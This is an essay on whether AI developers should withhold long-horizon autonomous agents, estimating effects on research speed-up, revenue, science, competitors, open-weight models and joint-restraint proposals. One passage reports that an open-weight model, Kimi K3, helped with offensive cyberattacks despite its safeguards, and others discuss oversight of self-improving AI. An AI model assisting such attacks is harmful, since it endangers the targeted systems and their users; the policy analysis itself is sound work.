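They measure capability with Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so they set the return at 1. The third quantity comes from the relation between training computation and the index, and is about 6.5. The second quantity, the proportional increase in research productivity from each extra index point, therefore has to exceed 1/6.5,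 or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

To estimate the actual figure, they took the fourfold gain from Anthropic's staff poll and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. That gives about 9% a point, too little for self-sustaining acceleration. This is a rough match because the poll asked about Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. They also think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. A doubling over the same 16 points, which is more than Anthropic claimed in August, would give about 4% a point.

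The speed-up formula shows how much harder the condition is to meet for a reasoner without autonomy. A reasoner that helps with 60% of the work and does that part ten times as fast speeds up research by a factor of 2.2. Another 15% gain would bring the speed-up to 2.5, the maximum for a model that helps with 60%. The next model could reach that maximum only by doing its share instantly, and the model after that could add nothing without helping with more of the work. Gaining 15% a point for 16 points would make research about nine times as fast, which requires a model that helps with at least 89% of the work.

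This result assumes that the model does a fixed share of the work. Scripted loops could raise that share without making the model an agent, and a better reasoner might interpret results that people now have to interpret themselves. Cunningham and colleagues also expect that the gain per point is already rising, though they are very uncertain about their inputs. A reasoner could exceed the 15% threshold for a few model generations while it takes over new kinds of work, then fall below it.

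The policy might even speed up progress in the narrow abilities that improve algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues distinguish from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow abilities are likely to improve fastest where a computer can check the work, as in mathematics and programming, and a developer who leaves out agent training will probably put more effort into those subjects.

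AI progress can also be self-reinforcing without AI doing any research. Better products bring in money, which companies spend on computing power to make the products better still. Withholding autonomy would weaken that cycle only by reducing sales.

### When restraint would slow self-improvement

The effect of restraint depends mainly on what share of the work a reasoner can do compared with an agent. The table assumes that either one does its share ten times as fast, and that passing work back and forth takes 5% of the original time with a reasoner and 0.5% with an agent. The shares are invented.

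| Assumption about research | Work the reasoner helps with | Work the agent helps with | Speed-up with reasoner | Speed-up with agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the time goes into long jobs such as repairing code and running experiments | 30% | 90% | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| Fixed programs can handle most of the repetition | 75% | 80% | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Most of the time goes into waiting for experiments to finish | 40% | 40% | 1.4 | 1.6 |

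Withholding long-term autonomy slows research a lot in the first case, a little in the second and hardly at all in the third. Anthropic's record of code output supports the first case for engineering, and the scripted loops support the second wherever a computer can score the result. A company's research includes both kinds of work, so the effect probably falls between the first two cases, unless computing power is scarce enough for the third to apply.

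Withholding long-term autonomy from a reasoner would make no difference if staff used it to build an agent that had it. The reasoner could help them design training environments, write reward code and analyse the agent's failures without acting for long periods itself. The company would have to forbid the project, because the reasoner's lack of autonomy would not prevent it. Limits on only certain models also free computing for other work. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August 2026, the computing it allotted to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models.

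A company could find out which row describes it by randomly assigning comparable research projects to three groups and comparing how long they take. All three groups would use the same model, one through a chat window, one through fixed loops and one through a full agent scaffold. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper check on the third row, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If the managers expect little from extra researchers alone, withholding agents would do little to slow the company's research or AI self-improvement.

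## What restraint would cost in revenue and in scientific results

A company that gave up agents would lose sales as well as research speed. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes how much of its revenue comes from agents and how much from chat and question answering, so outsiders must infer the split from company filings, executives' remarks and leaks.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic's revenue was $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the accounts it disclosed in October when it applied to sell shares to the public (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). The revenue came from subscriptions and metered usage, in which customers pay for each token, the word or word fragment that a model reads or writes. Metered usage made up 80% of the total (Grandhi, 2026, *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*). The share was similar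 in 2025, when metered usage brought in about $3.8 billion and subscriptions $789 million (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners*).

How customers pay doesn't show whether they use agents. A bank whose website answers questions with Claude pays by the token, while a programmer can run Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a monthly subscription. Sales by the token also include agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, such as Cursor, a coding tool that competes with Claude Code. Cursor's sales were running at $500 million a year in June 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic could soon be valued at $170 billion* (2025).

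Agents use far more tokens per job than chat does. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst attributes part of Anthropic's growth to customers deploying more agents that complete more steps. The cost can grow faster than the number of steps because a simple scaffold sends the whole log back to the model at each step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the log, the model reads about 20 million tokens over 200 steps, while a chat question might take 5,000. Developers usually charge less for repeated text, so the difference in price is smaller than the difference in tokens.

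Claude Code's sales give a rough minimum for the revenue that restraint would cost. Huxiu's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), a column from a Chinese business site, puts Claude Code's run rate, which projects recent sales over a whole year, at about $2.5 billion in February and over $14 billion in June. The column gives no source for these figures. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives the same February figure for Claude Code, and puts Anthropic's total run rate at $14 billion in February and more than $47 billion by late May. Huxiu puts the company's total at about $65 billion by the end of July.

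On these figures, Claude Code brought in about 18% of Anthropic's revenue in February and between 22% and 30% in June. The share from all agents must be higher, because it also includes Cursor and every other agent that runs on Claude. A range of 25% to 80% is therefore reasonable, and nothing in the accounts narrows it.

### What is known about OpenAI

OpenAI's mix is probably different, since it has more than a billion weekly users and sells many of them subscriptions. Its president, Greg Brockman, said its enterprise business doubled in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers*. The article also links to a report of his claim that enterprise sales now make up most of OpenAI's revenue. Those sales include ordinary chat accounts for office staff as well as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

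The more specific claims come from unnamed people. They told Bloomberg that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion, partly because of strong demand for coding software, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates*. The Tech Portal's *OpenAI generates $5.7Bn revenue in Q1 2026, around $1Bn ahead of Anthropic* (2026) relays a report by The Information that also credits coding products with much of the growth. The same report put Anthropic's first-quarter revenue at $4.8 billion, close to the $4.731 billion in Anthropic's later filing, which is some reason to trust the total for OpenAI. Neither report gives a figure for Codex.

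When a company is growing quickly, its run rate exceeds its revenue for the past year, so dividing a product's run rate by the company's reported revenue would exaggerate the product's share. OpenAI ended 2025 with a run rate above $20 billion, but its audited revenue for that year was $13.07 billion, according to Ámbito's *OpenAI alcanza ingresos anuales de u$s40.000 millones*.

### A simple estimate of the loss

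Suppose Anthropic had stopped selling models trained for long tasks in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives revenue of $16.956 billion for that quarter. The loss would be

loss = R × a × (1 − s × k)

Here R is revenue and a is the share of it that comes from agents. The term s is the share of agent customers, weighted by spending, who would stay for a strong reasoner, and k is what those customers would then spend as a fraction of what they spend on agents now.

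If all three fractions are 50%, agents bring in $8.5 billion. Customers who stay account for half of that spending, and they halve their bills, which leaves $2.1 billion. Anthropic would lose $6.4 billion in the quarter, or 37.5% of its revenue. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others at 50%, except in the last two rows.

| Assumption | Share of revenue lost | Loss in the quarter |
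|---|---|---|
| All three at 50% | 37.5% | $6.4 billion |
| Agents bring in 25% of revenue | 19% | $3.2 billion |
| Agents bring in 80% of revenue | 60% | $10.2 billion |
| 80% of agent customers stay | 30% | $5.1 billion |
| 20% of agent customers stay | 45% | $7.6 billion |
| Those who stay spend as much as before | 25% | $4.2 billion |
| Those who stay spend a fifth as much | 45% | $7.6 billion |
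| Agents 25%, 80% stay, same spending | 5% | $0.8 billion |
| Agents 80%, 20% stay, a fifth of the spending | 77% | $13.0 billion |

A developer considering the policy should start with the agent share, because it changes the result most and the company could look it up in its own records. OpenAI would lose $7.5 billion a year on a run rate of $40 billion if its agent share were 25% and the other two assumptions were both 50%.

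The share of customers who would stay is mostly guesswork. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* points out that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time. It also reports that five customers made up about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A few decisions could therefore move the result by several points. Many businesses do depend on their AI supplier, though. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* cites a poll of 500 American executives by the automation company Zapier, in which 47% expected that their businesses would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service. Such dependence may keep customers loyal to a supplier that still sells agents, but it would do less for a supplier that had just withdrawn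 them while rivals offered a replacement.

Customers who stay could also spend more than the token arithmetic implies, since one who builds a search loop around a reasoner may call it thousands of times a day. The formula leaves out new customers, such as laboratories that might start buying from the company if its reasoner were clearly the best at science. It also leaves out growth, although Anthropic's revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters. If agents produce more than their share of that growth, the loss will be larger a year later.

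### Why the timing of the decision matters

Almost all of the lost revenue would come out of Anthropic's profit. In the first half of 2026, the company spent about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing to serve paying customers, so losing $6.4 billion of sales would save only about $1 billion. Its third-quarter operating loss would have grown from $0.6 billion to about $6 billion. Anthropic could have offset part of this by renting less computing, since it spent $5.0 billion that quarter on short-term contracts.

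The long-term contracts are harder to escape. Anthropic's purchase commitments and signed leases come to about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to pay for these plans, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*. A few deals are flexible. For example, Anthropic can end its SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice from 2027. But a company that has promised this much money based on its agent sales may not be able to afford restraint, while one that chooses restraint before signing can plan for lower revenue. The cost depends on when a company makes that choice, as well as on what customers want.

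In August, Anthropic gave up some revenue by cutting off customers who were breaking its rules. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, they probably included AI companies that trained their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic estimates that these customers brought in 5–7% of its $33 billion revenue between January and September, or about $1.7–2.3 billion. It could therefore absorb a loss of about 5%, the smallest in the table, but cutting off rule-breakers who may have been helping competitors is much easier to justify to investors than withdrawing a product that honest customers like.

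### What users would lose

Customers pay for agents, but there is weaker evidence that agents make them much more profitable. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%.

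That flat figure doesn't show that agents are useless. It counts a company that gained 0.1% the same as one that gained 10%, so gains among the 37% could have grown a great deal. Profits may also lag behind adoption, because a company pays for software and reorganisation before it benefits. Still, the survey suggests that for many large companies, losing agents in 2026 would not yet have reduced profits.

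Programming has better data because researchers can count what programmers produce. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match (study described in MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*).

The bottleneck formula offers one explanation. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and accounted for 36% of the work of producing a release, output would rise by 30%. The other 64% would be deciding what to build, reviewing it, testing it and persuading people to use it. A model that reasons well could help with much of that work, particularly review, so a developer that kept improving reasoning but withheld agents might still deliver a good part of the benefit.

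But 30% more software is a large gain, and users would lose whatever part of it came from agents rather than simpler coding assistants. Release counts also leave out the repairs and internal tools that companies never publish. And if the extra releases are as useful as the old ones, the flat downloads may only mean that people have limited time to try new software.

The AI companies' own staff strongly prefer agents. OpenAI reported that 98% of its employees use Codex, though Constantin (2026) stresses in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* that every figure came from OpenAI. Since April 2026, the monthly Claude usage of Anthropic's staff, valued at customer prices, has exceeded the company's monthly spending on personnel excluding share awards, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Customer prices overstate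 what this usage costs Anthropic, because serving a dollar's worth takes about 15 cents of computing. They may also overstate its value, since staff who pay nothing will use a model for jobs that no customer would pay for. Still, a policy that covered internal use would take away tools that these employees rely on all day. On thezvi's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic also tells investors that it will fall behind its rivals unless AI speeds up its research.

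### Which scientific results needed autonomy

Scientific results are the main benefit the policy is supposed to preserve. Recent results differ greatly in how much they depended on a model working alone for a long time.

| Result | What kept the work going | Would the policy have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold's protein structures | Nothing; each prediction is a single calculation | No |
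| AlphaEvolve's faster matrix multiplication | A fixed program that scores each proposal | No, if the model inside needs no agent training |
| OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics manuscripts | A batch of AI runs | Probably not for most of them |
| The enzyme system that Anthropic announced | Disputed | Perhaps not the analysis |
| The disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture | A model built to work alone for very long periods | Unclear |
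| Anthropic's experiments on weak supervisors | Agents that designed and ran every experiment | Not entirely, but people or a fixed loop would have had to do more |
| The conversion of Bun to another programming language | A long chain of edits and tests | Probably |

Restraint sacrifices the least in mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. One result concerns the Riemann zeta function, which is closely related to the distribution of prime numbers. Another proves the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, for one family of shapes. OpenAI did not follow its standard procedure for the Hodge proof, and it warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

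A person or a short program could give a reasoner a list of open problems and pass each proof to Lean, so the output doesn't require a model that manages its own project. The slow part is checking the manuscripts that have no Lean proof. If a specialist needed two days for each, 100 manuscripts would take most of a working year, whether an agent or a reasoner wrote them.

The unit distance proof alone can't show whether a model without training for long independent work would have found it. Such training may teach a model to abandon a failing approach and return to it later, which also helps in mathematics. If so, restraint would mean losing some of the most difficult theorems. A developer could find out by giving the same unsolved problems and the same amount of computation to a reasoning-only version and an agent-trained version of a model.

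It can be hard to say who made a discovery. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports the response of a group in Copenhagen, which says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, people gathered the evidence and the model helped to interpret it, which a reasoning model without any autonomy can do when a chemist asks.

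If Claude found the system by searching through data and choosing its own next steps, the policy might have delayed the discovery. Researchers could test this by giving only the Copenhagen findings to a model trained before the announcement. If the model reached the same conclusion in one answer, the result would show that this discovery did not need an agent.

Anthropic's agents worked on the weak-supervisor problem for 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. If a person had needed to spend ten minutes on every hour of that work, starting experiments and pasting in results, it would have taken 133 hours of a researcher's time and added about $13,000 at $100 an hour. One such project would still be affordable, but a hundred would keep seven researchers busy for a year, and a laboratory without those seven people would have to drop most of the projects.

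Where research can be split into separate questions, the main loss is that the same staff could run fewer projects. The loss could be larger where each step depends on a long history that nobody can summarise in a prompt, as in large software systems and the months-long biomedical research that Zitnik has in mind. Scientists would have to keep track of that history themselves or write software to do it, so some treatments could arrive later. But a model that reasons better might point them to a useful experiment that an agent with weaker judgement would have missed.

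## Restraint when competitors and open models supply agents

When a company withholds agents, most of its customers can buy them from another company instead. Its restraint therefore reduces the world's use of agents by much less than it reduces the company's own sales, and the risk could rise if customers move to a supplier with weaker safeguards. The benefit depends on how soon rivals can match the withheld agents, whether any rivals also hold back, and whether rivals can build agents from the reasoning model the company still sells.

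### How much later the best agent arrives

Suppose the leading developer stops making agents and every other company carries on as before. The best agent in the world is then the nearest rival's. If the leader was L months ahead and time horizons double every d months, the best available time horizon is shorter by a factor of

2^(L/d)

In June 2026, Anthropic estimated that the time horizon of AI agents doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a developer with a two-month lead has a time horizon 2^(2/4), or about 1.4, times that of its nearest rival. If the leader chooses not to offer an agent with a 16-hour time horizon, the best agent on sale manages about 11 hours, and a rival sells a 16-hour agent two months later.

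Faster progress raises this factor but doesn't lengthen the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that meant a doubling time of two months, the factor would be 2, but the 16-hour agent would still arrive two months late.

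More rivals make a long lead less likely. Suppose each rival is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to six months behind the leader. With n rivals, the nearest is on average 6/(n + 1) months behind, which is three months with one rival, two with two and one with five. The corresponding factors are 1.7, 1.4 and 1.2. Restraint by a developer that is not in the lead does not delay the best agent.

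According to WPXI, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks only a few months usually separate the leading American companies and that their lead over Chinese developers rarely exceeds six to 12 months. The table applies the formula to leads in that range, with a doubling time of four months.

| Who stops making agents | Lead over the best remaining supplier | Factor | Best time horizon, instead of 16 hours |
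|---|---|---|---|
| One leader with a close rival | 1 month | 1.2 | 13.5 hours |
| One leader | 2 months | 1.4 | 11.3 hours |
| One leader with an unusually long lead | 4 months | 2.0 | 8 hours |
| All American companies | 6 months | 2.8 | 5.7 hours |
| All American companies | 12 months | 8.0 | 2 hours |

Each company that joins extends the delay only until the next company that has not joined catches up. If the leader and its nearest rival both stop, and a third company is three months behind the leader, the delay is three months.

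*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay that started much of the current debate, argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to make models safer. A single company with a two-month lead would provide between a twelfth and a sixth of that time. All American companies together would provide between a quarter of it and one year, the lower end of the essay's range.

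The formula assumes that rivals' speed stays the same, which is doubtful. The restrained company's former customers would be paying its rivals, who could spend the money on computing power. If this shortened their doubling time from 4 months to 3.6, the two-month delay would disappear after 18 months. But rivals may have been learning from the leader's agents. If losing that example lengthened their doubling time to 4.4 months, the delay would grow to about 3.6 months over the same period.

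In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, modeled the effect of Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by six weeks. The median result was that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two to three days later, because the company's other research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. A company that gave up agent training but kept improving everything else might likewise be able to catch up quickly if it changed its mind, so the delay would last only as long as the restraint.

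### Rivals' agents built on the restrained model

A rival can also use the restrained company's reasoner inside its own agent. Suppose a rival's agent has a 7% chance of making a fatal mistake at each difficult decision, which gives it a 50% chance of getting through about 9.5 of them. If sending each decision to the reasoner cuts the chance of a mistake to 5%, the agent gets through about 13.5 at the same odds. That is 1.4 times as many, the same factor that the leader's restraint was supposed to remove. If the chance falls to 3%, the agent gets through about 23, and the best agent in the world is then better than it would have been if the leader had not held back its own.

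That last comparison is exaggerated because it assumes that the leader's own agent would not also have improved. But it shows that, before selling the reasoner, the developer should measure how much a competing agent improves when it can consult the reasoner. The tests for latent agency described earlier do not measure this, because they look for ways to make the restrained model itself act, and here the rival's model is the one acting.

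The developer can forbid such use in its contracts and cut off customers who break the rule, as Anthropic did in August. Rule-breakers would be hard to detect, because a question from an agent can look exactly like one from a chemist.

Restraint does deprive rivals of some training data. Companies can train their models on a competitor's outputs, a practice called distillation, and long agent transcripts are valuable for this, but a company without strong agents produces none. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes a similar argument for slowing American companies even without an agreement with China, because Chinese companies would then have less capable American models to draw on. Rivals could still distill the restrained model's reasoning, and Shen and colleagues' chess results suggest that a better starting model improves faster with later training.

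### Influence, safety research and example

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for staying at the front because a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, which he calls a race to the top. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few recruits have done so. He acknowledges that this works better for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

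In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts part of this but draws a different conclusion. He points out that a company in second place can also pull others upwards. He also worries that recruits may praise whichever practice they think will get them hired, which would give other companies a false idea of what attracts staff. Nobody has measured how much influence depends on rank. A company that led in science and mathematics but sold no agents would probably keep some influence, particularly among researchers.

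A restrained company would have less money for safety research and fewer agents to study. If it spends a fixed share of revenue on that research, the 37.5% revenue loss in the middle case of the previous section would cut the budget by the same percentage. Amodei compares safety research on much weaker models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The company could study other companies' agents, but it couldn't repeat their training with one part removed, which is what METR wanted after the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic's experiment with 80 faulty training environments required training a model for agent work. A restrained company could still run such experiments on small models in isolation, but it would have to make an exception to its own rule.

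The evidence that restraint spreads by example is mixed. On September 12, the day Amodei promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction of Amodei's essay, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. But letting in evaluators costs little revenue. Nobody knows whether companies would also follow a competitor that gave up agents, because that would cost a great deal and no leading company has tried it.

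Google's recent releases suggest that rivals will quickly fill a gap left by a developer that holds back. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, and that Google says the last one ranks first on an index of coding agents. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse, but Amodei announced this only on November 30, so Google's releases were not a response to it.

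The announcement did not hurt Anthropic's share price, which rose 15.9% that day, according to the Associated Press. But the company kept all its existing agents on sale, and a single day's price can move for many reasons.

Anthropic's written policy has moved the other way. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company rolled back its pause commitment in February 2026 and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The delay formula partly justifies this, since a company with no lead delays nothing by stopping. But if every company adopted this condition, none would have to stop when several were level, which is when competition puts the most pressure on safety. A company can still do more than it promised, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next pretraining run in November although its American rivals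 were close behind.

### Open-weight agents

Competitors also include anyone who downloads an open-weight model. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the gap at three months and 7 points, so it had not narrowed on this measure.

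Other measurements show a longer gap. The UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that, on cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them (AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its own cybersecurity index, and it found a gap of about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*).

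All of these figures could be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. It concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a reported gap of four months would actually be nearly eight. However, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting can lower a model's score, which weakens this evidence.

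None of the studies measures time horizons directly. If the gap in time horizons were the same, and every closed developer withheld agents, a four-month gap would halve the best available time horizon, and a seven-month gap would cut it by a factor of 3.4.

Open models can already do useful agent work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. They say nobody used DeepSeek's earlier R1 for economically valuable work. Yandex and the developers of the older GLM-4.5 also prepared their open-weight models for agent work.

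Kimi K3 also shows how uneven the gap can be. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested K3 and found it was the best open-weight model on offensive cybersecurity but far behind the leading American models. It couldn't complete the hardest stages of attacks on flaws in the Chrome browser (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with the attacks.

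A rule that covered only closed models would therefore delay autonomous agents by several months and then move many users to agents that nobody supervises. A closed developer can watch how customers use an agent and withdraw it, but no one controls access to an open one. Open models are also much cheaper to run, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The delay could last longer if open developers had relied on distilling closed agents, but that is uncertain.

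To close this gap, a rule would have to apply when a developer publishes a model and hold the model to the same time-horizon limit even after light fine-tuning. Governments could also require companies that host open models to observe the limit, though this would not reach people who run the models on their own computers. A rule without China would miss the most capable open agents, because Z.ai (GLM), Moonshot (Kimi) and DeepSeek are all Chinese companies.

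### Proposals for joint restraint

Each company would lose less revenue by agreeing with its rivals to withhold agents than by withholding them alone. In the middle case, the loss would shrink from 37.5% to 25% if no rival sold agents and every agent customer stayed. But each company would then gain by breaking the agreement, which is why Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares them to the players in the prisoner's dilemma, who each do better by betraying the other even though both would do better by cooperating.

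None of the main routes to joint restraint limits autonomy as such. The table gives their state in early December 2026.

| Route | What it commits anyone to | Where it touches autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from AI company employees | Nothing; it is a request to the US government | Its subject is automated AI development |
| Amodei's five principles for a federal law | Nothing yet, though Anthropic has adopted some steps itself | A waiting period before new models help build their successors |
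| OpenAI's proposed capability limits | Nothing yet | A first threshold based on whether people can still supervise models |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, without legal force | Auditors could check agent training if a company let them |
| US–China dialogue | Both governments agreed to exchange views and set up a channel for incidents | Runaway agents are a shared concern |
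| State laws | Companies must publish their safety practices | A company could include a promise to withhold autonomy |

The letter appeared on July 28 with 1,324 signatures from employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, arguing that no company or country can slow it down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* emphasises that they did not ask for a pause.

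Amodei's November essay comes closest to proposing a limit on what agents may do. Under its proposed law, a company that developed a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version that exempts safety research. Lifland's model predicts that the longer wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months, assuming the policy began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. He stresses that these estimates are very uncertain.

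The waiting period limits one use of a model, regardless of how independently the model works. It would apply equally to a reasoner answering questions about AI research, and it would let a customer start a month-long agent run on the day of release. A regulator could come closer to withholding long-term autonomous action through another of Amodei's principles, which would let the government block models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A time horizon could be one of those thresholds, though a company that improved its safeguards enough could exceed it.

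OpenAI's proposal, published the same day as Amodei's, is almost the opposite of withholding autonomy. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* explains that OpenAI wants to measure this partly by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next word. A model that gave the actual next word a probability of 25% every time would have a perplexity of 4.

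A limit on perplexity would restrain the general knowledge that the policy is meant to improve. It would also fail to track agent skill, because a proof writer and a coding agent built from the same pretrained model would start with the same perplexity. Pachocki has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would check the figures and what would happen to a company that exceeded the limit.

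The agreement between Washington and Beijing sets no limits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. Before the two presidents met again in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

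State laws are further along, but they concern disclosure. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes several that require companies to explain their safety practices publicly, and argues that transparency is no longer enough. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Under such a law, a state could in principle limit autonomy.

*Coordinated Pausing*, an older research proposal, is closer to what joint restraint on autonomy would need than *Pacing the Frontier* and the accord, which leave open what triggers a slowdown. It proposes that developers stop certain work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. In one version, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all of them pause if any model fails. A similar agreement could have one auditor measure time horizons and read each company's list of training environments. If a company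 went over the limit, the others could resume. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do much of this checking. Amodei warns, however, that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* proposes a narrower rule that might be easier to agree on. The 2025 paper starts from the red line that no AI system should be able to improve itself or other systems without explicit human approval and help. It also calls for companies to detect internal agents that misuse computing power. But it acknowledges that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. Under a loose definition, a person who approves 400 actions an hour could meet the requirement.

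### Arguments against slowing down

The most influential objection to restraint is that a rival country would win. President Trump rejected Amodei's call in September, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Chinese officials and state media were also hostile. The Global Times described the call as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

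Amodei calls a complete stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He would slow development while restricting China's access to advanced chips, protecting models from theft and preventing unauthorised distillation. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

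Lifland thinks this is too optimistic. He believes making superintelligent AI safe requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China raced ahead, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing.

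Withholding only autonomy weakens the objection about China in science but strengthens it in practical use. American companies could keep their lead in mathematics, biology and analysis. But on Amodei's figures, Chinese companies would have agents as good as the ones the Americans gave up after six to 12 months, and would then move further ahead every month. Cyberattacks are the hardest case, because an agent can carry them out from anywhere, and a country with only question-answering models would need other ways to respond as quickly. A government could exempt defensive agents, but that would preserve the skill it had asked companies to withhold.

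Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects to the regulator. He argues that Amodei would give officials the power to switch AI off but doesn't explain how to keep them trustworthy, and that rules only rich companies can afford to follow let those companies shut out newcomers.

The concern about officials applies to any enforceable limit on autonomy, particularly one that depends on a disputed test. The concern about established companies applies less well, because agents probably bring in between a quarter and four-fifths of Anthropic's revenue, and a ban on strong agents would hurt the leading companies badly. Small companies would suffer most from the costs of proving that their models were weak, but a regulator could reduce those costs by paying for the tests or exempting models trained with little computing power.

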